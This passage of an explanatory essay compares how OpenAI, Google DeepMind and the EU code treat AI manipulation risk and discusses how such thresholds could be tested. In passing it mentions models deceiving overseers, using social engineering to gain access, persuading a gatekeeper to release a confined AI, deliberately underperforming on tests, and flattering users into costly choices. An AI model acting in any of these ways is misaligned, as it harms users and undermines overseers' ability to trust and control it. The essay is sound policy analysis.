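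Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the company's reasoning "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society but said this did not excuse OpenAI from tracking it. When he consulted OpenAI's own model o3, he got a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a subject of research.

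The removal affected elections more than escape, because the framework still covers models that fool their overseers but no longer covers those that sway voters. The second version introduced several "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting formal thresholds. One covers models that undermine their safeguards, including by deception. Another covers long tasks that a model carries out on its own, including successful "social engineering" (tricking people into granting access) where the task needs it.

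### Google's threshold and the European code

Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) took the opposite approach and announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a point at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company adds safeguards. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) links the threshold to the study of 10,101 people described earlier.

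The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably cause extra harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Google also sets "alert thresholds" to warn it when a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. A model that reaches the level needs a documented safety case before public release.

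Google calls its manipulation level exploratory and recommends only moderate security for models that reach it, because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI dropped persuasion for similar reasons, but Google used them to decide how strict to be. Like OpenAI, Google separates manipulation from escape. It classes manipulation as misuse by people and has a different threshold for models stealthy enough to get round basic oversight.

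The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary guide that developers can follow to show they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. It defines this as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets may be "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", so the definition covers both an electorate and a single gatekeeper.

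The code defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. Unlike most definitions, this one doesn't require intention, so a model trained on human ratings would count as deceptive if it regularly convinced judges of wrong answers. The code also treats speed as something that can make a risk worse rather than as a requirement, so it doesn't exclude slow manipulation, as OpenAI's fifth criterion might.

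The European rules led OpenAI to address manipulation again in its official documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company complies with the EU code and a California law, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. It sets numbered tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. The company thinks monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing before release. OpenAI said in its announcement that the foundation of its approach is still the Preparedness Framework, which does not include manipulation as a tracked category.

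### What would show that a model had crossed the line

| Framework | Where the line is | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Almost anyone acts against their own interest (Critical) | Hundreds of billions of dollars, or many deaths |
| Google, April 2026 | Substantial change of beliefs and behaviour where stakes are high | "Severe", with no figure |
| EU code, 2025 | Each developer sets its own | Significant impact on the EU market |
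| OpenAI, May 2026 | No tiers yet | Includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in one incident |

OpenAI's Medium level was the easiest to test because an experimenter can compare a model with randomly chosen people. In the 2026 contests, the AI moved opinion by about 13 points and random laypeople moved it by 4.7. Nobody has a similar measure of a "country-wide change agent". If OpenAI had kept the category, it would have had to decide whether a system that beats champion debaters was High. A High rating would have blocked the system's release unless safeguards lowered the score.

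The Critical level is testable in principle. If "almost anyone" means 95% of people, 59 successes in a row would support the claim with 95% confidence, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. But participants would have to act against their real interests, which no ethics committee is likely to allow. Opinion shifts are not a substitute for such actions, and even among people who began opposed, only 48% changed sides.

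Applying Google's threshold requires estimating harm as well as influence. Suppose a model talks to five million savers and raises the chance that each puts $10,000 into a fraudulent fund by two percentage points. Then 100,000 people would lose a total of $1 billion. An experiment can estimate the two-point increase, though experiments so far have used stakes of only a few dollars. The number of savers and the size of their losses have to be estimated in other ways. It is also unclear whether 100,000 separate losses would count as one "incident" under OpenAI's definition.

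The EU code lets developers choose their own criteria but is stricter about the evidence. Tests must be accurate and repeatable, and must indicate how a model will behave outside the test. Developers must guard against models that deliberately underperform and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. They must also keep monitoring a model after release. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office discussed using information about real-world use alongside pre-release tests at a meeting in July 2026. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act.

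Monitoring can detect influence operations because they leave traces, such as groups of linked accounts. A model's gradual effect on its own users is harder to detect because the company usually has no comparison group.

### What the two pictures bring out and what they hide

Turing's game made people consider that a false belief about who is speaking can hurt someone even if everything else the speaker says is true. The story of the confined AI drew attention to the person who reads its output, because sealed hardware won't contain the AI if that person can open it and wants to.

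Both ideas also assume a single conversation with a stranger, an alert judge, and a clear win or loss. Most people use AI differently. Someone who has consulted the same assistant every day for a year isn't on guard against it, and has good reason to trust it if its advice has usually been right. In the companionship experiment, people sought the AI's company more after a month of contact but enjoyed it less. California's companion chatbot law addresses this situation more directly than a rule modelled on one conversation could, because it applies to systems that can sustain a relationship.

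Flattery fits the two pictures even less well. Suppose Priya tells a chatbot that she wants to leave her job and open a café, and it praises the plan and every revision. It has never pretended to be human, and it has no goal of getting her to open a café. She could lose her savings without the chatbot having fooled an interrogator or persuaded a gatekeeper. Developers who train models on users' approval can produce this behaviour without anyone intending to manipulate her.

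Influence on many people can be important even if it is too small to see in any one of them. If an assistant with ten million voting users changes the vote of one in 500, it changes 20,000 votes. An experimenter would need about 980,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect in an evenly divided electorate. Human persuaders with different opinions partly cancel one another out, but a widely used model may influence people in the same direction in every conversation.

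A machine can also do harm without saying anything false. A pension company's chatbot might disclose that it is an AI and describe the company's own fund accurately, but never mention a cheaper one. California's bot law wouldn't apply, because it covers only bots that deceive people about both their identity and their content. The AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm, but a regulator would first have to decide whether leaving out the cheaper fund is manipulation, and philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins.

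### In defence of a clear result

The old tests still have some use despite these criticisms, because their outcomes are definite. A win rate can be compared with 50%, and a gatekeeper either opens the box or doesn't, so people who disagree can at least agree beforehand on what would prove them wrong. They can't do that with a standard like "substantially change beliefs". Without a definite outcome to measure, OpenAI and Google have had difficulty setting a threshold for manipulation.

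Broad worries about slow influence are also hard to disprove, because if an experiment finds no effect, someone can always answer that the influence is too gradual or too widely spread to show. The eight-week trial of stealth persuasion is useful here because it lasted much longer than one conversation and had a measurable outcome. It found little effect on political views, which counts against the assumption that more contact must produce more persuasion, though an assistant that people have chosen and come to trust might persuade them more.

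Researchers can keep the tests' clear outcome but change the setup. They could randomly assign people to assistants that do or don't favour a particular product, let them use the assistants for months, and then record what they buy. To test flattery, they could vary how readily an assistant praises business plans and have independent experts judge the plans users choose. Neither experiment would need an interrogator or a gatekeeper, and in both the researchers could say in advance which result would count against their hypothesis.
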